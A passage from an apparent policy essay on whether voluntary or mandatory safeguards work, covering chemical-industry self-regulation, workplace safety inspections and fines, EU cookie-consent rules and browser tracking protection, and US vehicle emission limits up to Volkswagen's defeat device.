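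King and Lenox describe how pollution could rise after a firm promises to reduce it, because membership can act as a smoke screen. When all members display the same emblem, outsiders find it harder to tell careful firms from careless ones, and after an accident a member can argue that it followed accepted practice. A dirty firm therefore has a good reason to join, and less reason to spend money on cleaning up once it has. A voluntary code made of procedures allows paper compliance just as a mandate does, though critics usually associate the problem with mandates.

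### Accidents at member plants

The results for safety are better. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US national commission recommended that offshore drillers set up a programme modelled on Responsible Care, although no study had tested whether Responsible Care prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran first tested this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital.

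Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants as their instrument for joining the programme. The Clean Air Act requires plants to cut these pollutants, so a firm that emits a lot of them must clean up whether or not it joins, and joining gives it good publicity for doing so. They argue that this share does not directly affect accidents, because the equipment that burns off or absorbs fumes is separate from the guards and pressure controls that protect workers.

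| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 |
| Members, estimated with the programme | 1.32 |
| Members, estimated without the programme | 4.31 |

Members had more accidents than non-members, but on this estimate they had 69 per cent fewer than they would have had without Responsible Care, a reduction of 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year.

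That is a very large effect for a programme without audits, and it depends on the unobservable figure in the last row of the table, which assumes that member plants were naturally almost four times as dangerous as non-member plants. The result is also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents could easily be due to chance. When the researchers matched member plants with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. By a rough calculation, that is a fall of a little under 30 per cent, which is more believable and still worthwhile.

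Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast between accidents and pollution to the firm's own costs and benefits. An accident can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some accidents just by paying attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by requiring self-audits and a chief executive's signature, and by having executives from leading firms press lagging firms at regular meetings. Reducing toxic releases, however, often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals involved, so a firm might gain nothing by releasing less of them. If this explanation is right, a voluntary safeguard can work without outside enforcement when the firm bears much of the harm, but is unlikely to when the harm falls on the neighbours.

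### Outside certification and lighter inspection

The industry changed the programme after the period these studies cover. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry representative quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In 2005 it made independent certification mandatory for every participant (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credited his work with Lenox for directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

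Certification means that a firm is no longer the only judge of its own progress, but it does not set a limit on pollution. An auditor can confirm that a company has the management system it describes and still find it hard to tell whether the system has reduced harm. King argues that successful programmes need pressure as well as an impartial check, and that either campaign groups or the threat of government regulation can supply that pressure.

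Responsible Care members may have faced less government pressure. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) examined inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. They concentrated on planned inspections, because other types follow a complaint, an accident or some other event at the plant. Members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and the inspections they did have may have been more lenient. Members were no less likely to be inspected overall.

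If programme members were safer, as the accident study suggests, inspecting them less would be a sensible use of inspectors' time. But if OSHA treats membership itself as proof of safety, the voluntary programme can weaken mandatory inspection. How much that matters depends on what inspections achieve.

### What a random inspection achieves

Inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have had accidents or complaints, so comparing inspected workplaces with others can make inspections look useless or even harmful. California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for a random inspection but did not receive one.

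Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and injury costs by 26 per cent at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. The larger fall in costs may mean that inspections prevented serious injuries in particular, though a few expensive claims can greatly change a cost figure. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the researchers had found no reduction in sales or credit ratings and no effect on employment or wages.

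All 818 workplaces were subject to the same safety rules, so the study measures how much inspections add to a mandate's effect, not the effect of the mandate itself. In the terms used earlier, this is mostly a gain in fidelity. The study probably understates the value of having inspectors at all, because workplaces in the comparison group also knew they might be inspected. The sample was not specific to chemical plants.

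The main weakness of inspection is that it reaches few workplaces. OSHA visits less than 1 per cent of the more than 8 million workplaces under its jurisdiction each year. If every visit reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent for a single year, and the inspected workplaces were typical, the visits would prevent less than 0.1 per cent of all injuries. Inspection can prevent many more only if its effects last, inspectors pick unusually dangerous workplaces, or the prospect of a visit changes behaviour elsewhere.

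Pedersen (2000), in *Industrial Responses to Constrained OSHA Regulation*, found some evidence of a wider influence. The study compared national surveys of manufacturers from the early 1970s, when OSHA was just starting work, and the early 1980s. Among plants with fewer than 200 workers, more had taken on their own safety specialists in the industries that OSHA inspected and fined most heavily. The correlations were moderately strong, at 0.5 to 0.6, but covered only 17 broad industries. The pattern may arise because dangerous industries both attract more inspections and hire more safety staff. Pedersen found no similar pattern for industrial hygienists, who deal with hazards such as fumes and dust.

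### How firms respond to penalties

A firm can also respond to enforcement narrowly, by correcting only what the inspector found. Fan, Yeung and colleagues, in *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety*, examined 2,965 listed American manufacturers. Firms with more past violations were less likely to break the same clause again, but they were more likely to break others and had more violations in total. This may be partly because badly run firms break many rules. Enforcement worked better when penalties were stringent, and also when firms were certified under OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing workplace safety. The mandated and voluntary measures seem to have strengthened each other.

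In *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, the economist Taylor Watson (2025) examined how OSHA fines affect businesses. Watson compared 3,600 plants that were fined after their first surprise inspection, between 2000 and 2015, with 3,600 similar plants that were inspected but not fined. At plants fined less than $100 per worker, employment rose relative to the unfined plants, by nearly 5 per cent at its peak. Their yearly chance of closure, normally about 1 per cent, fell by about half a percentage point. At plants with higher fines, employment fell for a time and closures became more common.

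A small fine is unlikely to help a business by itself. Watson's explanation is that OSHA makes a fined plant fix its hazards, and that some of these repairs bring savings the plant's managers had overlooked. Protecting workers from lead often requires little more than washing contaminated clothing, and the average fine for a lead violation is $12 per worker. Protecting them from methylene chloride, a solvent, requires expensive ventilation and monitoring, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. Large fines therefore tend to accompany repairs that benefit workers but cost the firm more than it gets back.

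Neither group's change in employment was statistically significant when averaged over the years after the inspection, and the fall in closures after small fines was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Watson measured employment and closures, so the study cannot show whether larger fines prevented more injuries.

Still, the explanation weakens a common argument for leaving safety to firms, that they will adopt any measure that pays for itself. A manager assessing risks can miss a cheap repair that an inspector would insist on. Managers will also tend to reject an expensive repair whose benefits go mainly to workers, even when they have judged the risk correctly.

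### When firms keep a promise to regulate themselves

In 2010, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked when a firm that promises to regulate itself actually does so. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to regulating themselves under the EPA's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations and take steps to prevent new ones. Because this commitment could be merely symbolic, Short and Toffel used the facilities' later compliance practices and results to judge whether they had followed through.

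Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to self-regulate when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance history, which most needed to change, were significantly less likely to keep their promises.

Surveillance and threats both put pressure on firms, but they had opposite effects. One possible reason is that a firm that expects frequent inspections has to worry about the actual state of its plant, while a firm that signs up to escape a penalty may get most of what it wants just by signing. Short and Toffel argue that explicit threats can also undermine a firm's sense of obligation, much as the fine may have done for parents in Haifa.

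Selection could produce the same pattern. Firms that sign only when threatened may have been less committed from the start, while those that come forward unprompted include the most conscientious. If threats damage motivation, a regulator could get better results from the same firms by dropping the threats. But if threats only bring in reluctant firms, dropping them would raise the average quality of the promises and reduce their number.

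The study could not settle this, because regulators did not assign surveillance or threats at random. Official compliance records are also an imperfect measure, since inspectors find more violations where they look more often. The firms had promised to do things the law already required, so the findings are better evidence of how seriously firms carry out a commitment than of whether they would accept new limits voluntarily.

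Even so, Short and Toffel's results bear directly on safeguards that firms adopt for fear of a penalty. They suggest that firms may implement such safeguards less faithfully than those they adopt without the threat. The results also suggest that withdrawing the inspectors would make things worse, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

In a companion study, *Coming Clean…and Cleaning Up?*, Toffel and Short found that regulators did reduce their scrutiny of facilities that had reported their own violations, especially those with strong past records. These facilities' compliance later improved, so the reduced scrutiny does not seem to have done obvious damage. Reducing scrutiny mainly for facilities with good records also limits the risk, because those with bad records are the least likely to keep their promises.

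## Cookie banners and browser tracking protection

A researcher with one computer can check thousands of websites in a few weeks, so there is an unusually full record of how firms comply with Europe's rules on web tracking. Apart from those rules, Apple and Mozilla voluntarily limited tracking in their browsers. Google promised to do the same in Chrome but later abandoned the plan.

### How cookies track people, and what EU law requires

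A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser, which sends it back on later visits. Websites use cookies to keep people logged in and to keep track of what is in their shopping baskets. Companies can also use them to track people across websites. Many pages load material from outside companies, such as advertising networks, and each company can store its own cookie, called a third-party cookie, with an identifying number. When the person opens another site that uses the same network, the browser sends the number back to the network, which can add the visit to its profile of that person.

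Two EU laws govern cookie banners. The ePrivacy Directive requires a site to get consent before storing or reading anything on a visitor's device that is not strictly necessary for the service the visitor requested. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, raised the standard by requiring consent to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues explain in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) that a site may not treat continued browsing or a pre-ticked box as consent, and that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Many regulators also hold that rejecting must be as easy as accepting, though they disagree about whether the two buttons must appear side by side.

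Neither law requires a banner, and a site can comply without one by setting only necessary cookies. But tracking brings in advertising money, and sites can continue it if users consent, so many sites chose to ask. An industry of consent management platforms developed to supply ready-made banners. Each site therefore designs its own consent request and has a financial interest in users accepting.

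### How the design of a banner changes the answer

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) measured how much the design matters by showing different notices in rotation to more than 80,000 visitors to a German-language shopping site. One type of notice listed several categories of cookies with a tick box for each. Among visitors who submitted a choice, 0.16 per cent accepted every category when the boxes started empty (about 2 people out of 1,239), compared with 83.55 per cent when the boxes started ticked.

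These percentages exclude visitors who ignored the notice, as most did. Among everyone who saw pre-ticked boxes, around 30 per cent of phone users and 10 per cent of computer users accepted everything. The ticks still had a very large effect, and it was not limited to one shop. Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners, gave the researchers data from 2,000 sites, where acceptance was 5.59 per cent with empty boxes and 98.84 per cent with ticked ones.

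When the notice had plain, equally prominent "accept" and "decline" buttons, more visitors accepted than declined, so it would be wrong to conclude that almost nobody is willing to accept cookies. Many people seem to have no firm view and choose whichever option takes the least effort. Some also misunderstand the question. Of 94 people who told the researchers what they thought accepting would do, 21 believed the site would work only if they agreed.

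In a small experiment, Nouwens and colleagues tested eight banner designs on 40 people and found that removing the reject button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Many companies evidently expected the same result. The researchers also examined 680 popular British sites that used the five leading consent platforms, and only 11.8 per cent met a minimal reading of the law. The rest looked compliant because they had a banner, but many didn't give visitors a real choice.

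### Reject buttons from 2018 to 2024

The longest record of what happened next comes from Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*. They followed 11,364 popular websites in 30 European countries, up to 500 per country, from September 2018 to September 2024. They replayed archived copies from 25 dates and used software to find each banner and classify its buttons. Their main test of compliance was whether the banner offered a way to reject tracking.

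The software found a banner on 2,479 sites throughout the period. In September 2018, 73 of these (2.94 per cent) let visitors reject as well as accept. Six years later, 760 did (30.66 per cent). Because the comparison follows the same sites, newer sites with better banners cannot explain the rise. The GDPR applied to all of these sites from the start, so researchers who stopped in 2019 would have concluded that the consent rule had almost completely failed. Fidelity grew with time here, whereas one would expect it to level off if firms did the minimum by the deadline and then stopped.

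Much of the growth in reject options came during 2022 and between December 2023 and September 2024. The first increase came after the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, ruled against Google and Meta on 31 December 2021 because their banners had an accept button but no reject button beside it. In March 2022, 16.08 per cent more French sites had a reject option, and a further 21.69 per cent had added one by September, after Google announced that it would redesign its banner.

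The CNIL had published a recommendation on cookies in January 2020 and had given companies until March 2021 to comply. Neither date brought a similar jump. In France, at least, companies seem to have responded to a penalty against a famous firm rather than to guidance on the rules. But the evidence is thin because the French sample contained only 81 sites with a permanent banner, and even the larger jump involved fewer than 20 of them.

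Dimova and colleagues also compared countries. The share of banners with a reject option correlated moderately with the number of enforcement cases about cookies (r = 0.42) and more strongly with whether the national regulator had published guidance (r = 0.62). Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation between countries that each factor could account for, about 18 per cent for enforcement and 38 per cent for guidance. A few of the countries show how loose the relationship is:

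| Country | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases | Guidance published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 60.6% | 15 | 2020 |
| Spain | 43.2% | 74 | 2019, 2020, 2023 |
| Slovakia | 42.7% | None recorded | None recorded |
| France | 42.0% | 43 | 2020 |
| Belgium | 31.0% | 34 | 2023 |
| Lithuania | 14.1% | None recorded | None recorded |

Slovakia did as well as Spain without any recorded cases, perhaps because companies there copied banners from countries with stricter regulators. The stronger correlation for guidance is also hard to reconcile with what happened in France. One reason may be that the measure is crude, since it records only whether a regulator had issued guidance, even if that was in 2023, late in the period. Regulators that write guidance may also have more staff, or serve a public that cares more about privacy.

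Pressure from a private group also led sites to change their banners. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, brought complaints about 500 sites that used banners from OneTrust, one of the largest consent platforms. By August, 42 per cent of those sites had fixed the problems. Among all OneTrust banners in the archive study, the share with a reject option rose from 33.33 per cent in March 2021 to 47.47 per cent in December 2022.

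The platforms did little to improve the banners, and no major platform ever made a reject option universal among its customers. In 2024, 55 per cent of the sites using Cookiebot offered one, but only 13 per cent of those using a free tool called Cookies Consent did. Dimova and colleagues conclude that site owners, whom the complaints and fines targeted, made most of the improvements. A regulator that acted against a platform could change thousands of banners at once, as Nouwens and colleagues had suggested in 2020.

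The study has serious limits. When the researchers checked 500 sites by hand, they found that the software captured only 53.2 per cent of the banners. Among sites that used a known platform, the share of banners it missed grew from 41 to 50 per cent over the six years. The missing banners came from many suppliers, which makes a false trend less likely but does not rule one out. When comparing countries and platforms, the researchers counted a reject option on any page of the banner, which is a generous test because consent rises so much when the option is not on the first page.

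Even in France, the link between regulators' actions and better banners is only a correlation, because noyb's complaints came at around the same time as the CNIL's ruling. One of the researchers, Vincent Toubiana, works for the CNIL, which has an interest in showing that its penalties work. But the study also reports that the CNIL's guidance had no visible effect.

### What happens after a visitor rejects

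A reject button is useful only if clicking it stops the tracking. For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) built a program that clicked the buttons on cookie banners and recorded which cookies the sites then set. They started from a list of 97,000 websites popular in Europe. Of the notices with an accept button, 56.7 per cent had no reject button. Of the 16,231 sites with a reject button, 65.4 per cent still set analytics or advertising cookies after the program clicked it.

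Sites among the top 1,000 in their country were more likely than others to show a notice and to include a reject button. Yet 70 per cent of those with a button set tracking cookies after a rejection, compared with about 57 per cent of much less popular sites. This is a measurable form of paper compliance, and it suggests that privacy has improved less than the rise in reject buttons would imply.

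But the test was strict, because a site failed by setting two such cookies after a rejection, even if it would have set fifty after an acceptance. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, measured the amount of tracking instead. In May 2026 they visited 2,061 sites from the United Kingdom and counted the requests each page sent to known trackers. The UK kept the GDPR's consent standard after leaving the EU.

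| | Before any choice | After accepting | After rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tracker requests per site | 43.4 | 218.5 | 44.5 |
| Median tracker requests per site | 16 | 51 | 18 |
| Sites measured | 1,058 | 899 | 602 |

The mean number of tracker requests was about 80 per cent lower after rejecting cookies than after accepting them. The median, which a few extreme sites cannot distort, was about 65 per cent lower. The accept and reject columns cover different sets of sites because the program could not complete both clicks on every site. Of the 590 sites where it could, 451 had fewer requests after rejection than after acceptance, and only 38 had more.

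The two studies are compatible if most sites reduce tracking when a visitor refuses consent but few stop it completely. Much of the remaining tracking starts before the visitor responds to the banner, although the law requires consent first.

Refusing cookies on one site may also fail because the visitor accepted them on another. Suppose someone accepts cookies on a recipe site, and an advertising network stores an identifying number in their browser. If they then open a news site that uses the same network, the browser may send the number while the page loads, before they can click reject. Rasaii, Dao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* by accepting banners on thousands of sites and then visiting thousands of others that offered a reject option.

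Before the visitor had made a choice, around half of the sites in the second group sent at least one cookie carried over from the first group. Rejecting the banner had no immediate effect, but after the researchers reloaded the page, sites stopped sending about 25 per cent of these cookies. In one set of tests, more than 35 per cent of the carried-over cookies came from just 90 sites that made visitors either accept tracking or pay. A person who refuses tracking wherever refusal is free may therefore still carry identifiers from the few sites that charge for refusal.

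### How much tracking the rules prevent

A rough calculation shows how these findings combine. Suppose that 31 per cent of banners have a reject option, as in the archive study, that 40 per cent of visitors use the option where it exists, and that each rejection avoids 80 per cent of tracker requests:

0.31 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.10

Reject buttons would then prevent about a tenth of the tracking that would occur if every visitor accepted. This result is an illustration and should not be quoted as an estimate, because the first input describes archived European sites in 2024, the second is an assumption, and the third comes from globally popular sites that researchers visited from Britain in 2026. The result also depends heavily on the first input. About two-thirds of the notices in the 2026 sample had a reject button, and using that figure instead would raise the result to 21 per cent.

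The calculation leaves out another way the law can protect people. If a site waits for consent before tracking anyone, visitors who ignore the banner are as safe as those who reject it. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, opened the same 420 globally popular sites from computers in ten countries, left the banners unanswered and counted the trackers each page contacted. The average was 4.8 per site from Germany and Spain, about half the 9.7 from the eight countries outside the EU.

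Since the sites were identical, operators must have treated visitors differently by location. The law is the most likely reason, but advertisers also value some audiences more than others, which may help explain why the highest figures came from the United States and Australia. Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa also require opt-in consent, but their regulators have done little to enforce it against web tracking. Visitors there encountered more trackers than visitors in Germany and Spain, but fewer than visitors in the United States. Two EU countries provide limited evidence for a general claim, but the pattern suggests that an opt-in law needs an active regulator to have its full effect.

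If these figures are roughly right, the consent rule protects people mainly by changing what happens when they do nothing. Anyone who clicks "accept" loses that protection, which is why sites design the button so carefully.

### Protection built into browsers and phones

A browser can limit tracking without asking the user. Apple's Safari began restricting trackers' cookies in 2017 and has blocked all third-party cookies by default since March 2020. Mozilla's Firefox has blocked cookies from known trackers by default since 2019. In 2022 it also began storing cookies separately for each website, so a tracker that sets a cookie on a recipe site cannot read it on a news site. This feature is meant to prevent the kind of carry-over that Rasaii and colleagues measured, and they switched it off for their main tests.

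These protections score highly on fidelity. The software applies the same rule on every site, however misleading the banner, and the user does not have to understand the rule. Their weakness is adoption, since Safari and Firefox together account for only about a fifth of the world's web browsing. If the protections stopped half of the tracking in those browsers, they would prevent about a tenth of all tracking, much the same as in the illustration for reject buttons. The true share is unknown, partly because trackers can use alternatives to cookies, such as fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its combination of settings, screen size and other features.

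Apple went further on the iPhone, where apps have had to ask permission since April 2021 before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone withholds the advertising identifier that had made such tracking easy. Estimates of how many people agree range from about a quarter to about half, depending on whom the analysts count. In February 2022 Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Meta had some reason to exaggerate the loss, but the prompt clearly affected the advertising business.

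Its effect on privacy is less clear. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), by Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at the University of Oxford, compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. Apps could no longer obtain the identifier without permission, but the amount of tracking software in them had hardly changed. Some had begun to build a substitute identifier by fingerprinting, which Apple's rules forbid.

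Like a cookie banner, Apple's prompt asks a person to allow or refuse tracking. But Apple controls the buttons and the phone carries out the answer, so the company that wants the data can less easily hide the option to refuse or ignore a refusal. This suggests that much of the trouble with banners comes from letting each site write its own question, and would have arisen whether or not a law had prompted the site to ask.

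### Commercial motives and competition cases

Apple earns most of its money from devices and services, so it can restrict other companies' advertising without losing much revenue and use privacy to sell phones. It also sells advertisements in its own App Store, which made competitors suspicious of its tracking prompt. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million for how it had introduced the system. The authority found the method neither necessary nor proportionate, though it did not object to the aim of protecting privacy. Apple's prompt did not satisfy the legal rules on consent, so other companies' apps had to ask again with their own banner, which meant that users had to agree twice to be tracked even though a single refusal was enough to prevent it.

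Italy's competition authority fined Apple €98.6 million on similar grounds in December 2025. Two months earlier, Apple had said that such pressure might force it to withdraw the feature in Europe. A voluntary safeguard can thus conflict with the law, particularly when the firm that offers it also competes with the firms it restricts.

Google faced the opposite incentives. It earns about 77 per cent of its revenue from advertising, according to figures quoted by Rasaii and colleagues. Its Chrome browser accounts for roughly two-thirds of web browsing. In January 2020 it announced that it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years and replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that would let advertisers reach people by broad interest without tracking each person across the web. If it had done so, the share of browsing covered by default blocking would have risen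 from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths.

In 2019 Google published an experiment in which switching off third-party cookies reduced the advertising revenue of 500 large publishers by an average of 52 per cent. Google postponed its planned removal of these cookies three times. In July 2024 it gave up the plan and proposed to let users choose instead. In April 2025 it decided against introducing a separate prompt for that choice, and in October it retired most of the tools meant to replace the cookies.

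Competition law had complicated the plan early on. Rival advertising companies pointed out that they would lose their main source of data, while Google would still learn a lot about people from its search engine, YouTube and other services. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation in January 2021. A year later it accepted binding commitments from Google not to remove the cookies until the authority's concerns were settled. It released Google from the commitments in October 2025, after Google had dropped the plan.

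The authority is therefore partly responsible for the delay, but probably not for the outcome. It never required Google to keep third-party cookies permanently, and advertisers and publishers had also pressed for them to stay. No law obliged Google to remove the cookies, so it was free to change its mind when the costs became clear. Safari and Firefox have kept their restrictions for years, and the costs of those restrictions fall mostly on other companies. Apple and Mozilla still depend partly on advertising, since Google pays both large sums to be the default search engine in their browsers.

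### The EU's proposal for a signal from the browser

The two approaches could be combined by letting people state their choice once, in the browser, and legally requiring every site to respect it. Purely voluntary versions have done poorly. Nouwens and colleagues describe an early one, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, which let sites publish their privacy policies in a form that browsers could read. It never spread widely, partly because site owners found it too complicated and partly because nothing forced browser makers to use it.

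California law requires businesses to treat a newer signal, Global Privacy Control, as a valid request not to sell a person's data. The GDPR does not mention the signal, so its legal force in the EU is unclear. But when Rasaii and colleagues turned it on and visited sites from a server in the EU, without clicking on any banner, the number of carried-over cookies fell by about 30 per cent on average.

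In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to give such signals legal force across the EU. The proposal, Article 88b, was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and other digital laws. It would have required browsers to let users signal consent or refusal, and most websites to obey the signal. Dimova and colleagues support the idea because a standard signal would remove the differences between banners and simplify regulators' work.

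Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out* that the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, removed the article from its draft on 18 June 2026. Dachwitz (2026) attributes the decision to intensive lobbying in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* and names Germany and Google among those who wanted to keep banners. In September, a coalition of 19 civil society organisations, businesses and academics called on the EU to "kill the cookie banner" in noyb's *Open Letter*.

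They did not persuade the governments. The negotiating position the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 places no obligation on browsers (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The Council would instead make banners rarer. A site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and would not need consent for cookies that measure contextual advertising or limit how often a person sees the same advertisement (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). There are further exemptions for measuring a site's audience and keeping a device secure (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

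The waiting period would strengthen a refusal. The exemptions would spare people some interruptions by removing their choice over certain cookies, so fewer banners would not necessarily mean less data collection. None of this is law yet. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found the political camps in the European Parliament still far apart in early October. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations on a final text can begin only after that. It could still try to restore the browser signal.

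## Exhaust limits, the Volkswagen fraud and on-road testing

Measuring a car's exhaust takes special equipment, and for decades regulators did it almost entirely in laboratories. Under American limits enforced this way, the pollution from a new car fell by more than 99 per cent. But Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed the same laboratory test and polluted heavily on the road.

### The 1970 limits and the catalytic converter

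Petrol engines emit poisonous carbon monoxide. They also emit hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) and nitrogen oxides, which together form smog. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut all three by about 90 per cent within five or six years.

Nobody was yet mass-producing a device that could do this. The leading candidate was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe that contains platinum or similar metals. The metals make the pollutants react to form harmless gases but are not used up themselves. Lead coats the metals and stops them working, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol.

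The Act allowed the EPA's administrator to postpone the 1975 limits by one year if the companies had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology was still not available. Volvo and four American manufacturers asked for the extra year, and the administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all in May 1972. The American firms appealed, and in February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the agency in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (Leventhal, 1973). The judges thought that wrongly refusing a delay could do more damage than wrongly granting one.

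At the new hearings every carmaker argued that catalysts were not ready, according to the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). Ruckelshaus granted the year's delay in April 1973 but set interim limits, which were strict enough in California to require converters on all new passenger cars and looser elsewhere. Californians bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so each firm would have to learn to mass-produce converters but would not risk its whole output. Time reported that the chairman of General Motors was still "dismayed".

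An article from *Science*, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975), recalls that General Motors had called catalytic converters on its 1975 models out of the question, then fitted them to 85 per cent of its cars. The converters saved fuel, because engineers could tune the engine for efficiency while the catalyst cleaned the exhaust. This account is slightly unfair to General Motors, which had told the EPA in 1973 that a limited introduction was feasible, but the industry as a whole had clearly been too pessimistic.

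At the carmakers' request, Congress delayed the limits in 1974 and again in 1977, when it also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1 gram per mile (EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994)).

| Pollutant | Car without controls (grams per mile) | Limit set under the 1970 Act | Original deadline (model year) | Limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
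| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1976 | From 1994 |

The limits therefore arrived between 5 and 18 years late, and a critic of mandates could fairly call the original dates unrealistic. But by 1975 the interim limits had achieved 83 per cent of the final goal for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and Congress postponed the rest but did not abandon it.

### How much of the improvement the limits caused

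Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues assembled half a century of American test records for *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (2023). The average new car emitted 83 grams of carbon monoxide per mile in the 1960s and 0.5 grams in 2020, a fall of 99.4 per cent. Hydrocarbon emissions fell by 99.7 per cent and nitrogen oxide emissions by 99.5 per cent.

Cars improved in many ways over those decades, so the researchers used differences in timing to isolate the effect of the law. California limited carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from the 1966 models, two years before the rest of the country. Emissions of both fell in California in 1966 and elsewhere only in 1968. Nitrogen oxides, which no rule yet limited, rose slightly. For later years the researchers compared cars with light trucks, whose limits tightened by different amounts. They found that emissions fell by roughly 5 to 10 per cent when a limit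 became 10 per cent stricter, and concluded that the limits caused between half and all of the decline.

Voluntary effort had achieved very little by comparison, as emissions per mile were flat before the first limits. A cleaner exhaust does not make a car nicer to drive, and buyers could not easily find out how much a model polluted, so carmakers had little to gain from reducing pollution. In 1969 the big manufacturers also settled a federal lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, notes that the settlement barred them from sharing research on the subject, which left regulators and firms short of information when the new law arrived.

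The figures for new cars come from the laboratory test, which a manufacturer can manipulate. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore checked them against 65 million tests of used vehicles, including readings from roadside sensors that shine a beam through the exhaust of passing cars. In Colorado, which has the best inspection data, used cars from model year 2010 emitted roughly 90 per cent less than those from 1982. New-car tests showed a similar fall over the same period. The roadside readings are too imprecise to confirm the exact size of the fall, but they are a useful check because test-detecting software cannot distort them.

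Manufacturers also did more than the law demanded. In the years the researchers plotted, new vehicles emitted about half of what the limits allowed. Manufacturers left this margin because the EPA required further tests on cars several years old and could order a recall if they failed. Carmakers recalled 80 million vehicles for emissions faults between 1975 and 2008, about 16 per cent of those sold, although some of the recalls were for minor faults.

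The main weakness of the limits is that they apply almost entirely to new vehicles, while cars more than 10 to 15 years old produce most of the pollution in any given year. Stricter limits can also keep old cars on the road longer by making replacements more expensive. Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that higher annual fees on old, dirty cars would bring larger gains than tighter limits, though poorer households would pay much of the cost. They still estimate that the benefits of the limits in force from 2004 are 10 to 15 times the costs.

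### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

In the American laboratory test, a car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that works like a treadmill. A driver follows a published schedule that fixes the speed at every second for about half an hour. The rules also specify the chemistry of the fuel. This lets regulators compare cars fairly, but it also lets engineers know in advance exactly what a car will be doing when its exhaust is measured.

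Software controls the exhaust treatment in a modern car, and changing the settings is sometimes justified, for example while the engine is starting. American law requires manufacturers to disclose and justify these adjustments. An adjustment that weakens the emission controls in normal driving is an illegal defeat device unless the official test substantially covers those conditions, the car needs the adjustment to prevent damage or an accident, or it goes no further than starting the engine requires.

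When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it agreed a statement of facts with the Justice Department that described its defeat device. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel for the American market, where a much stricter nitrogen oxide limit was about to take full effect. Managers realised that they could not meet the limit with a car that enough people would want to buy. They had the engineers write software that compared the car's driving with the published test schedules. The car ran its full emission controls when the pattern matched, and otherwise emitted up to 35 times the limit.

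Some engineers objected. At a meeting in November 2006 a senior manager told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

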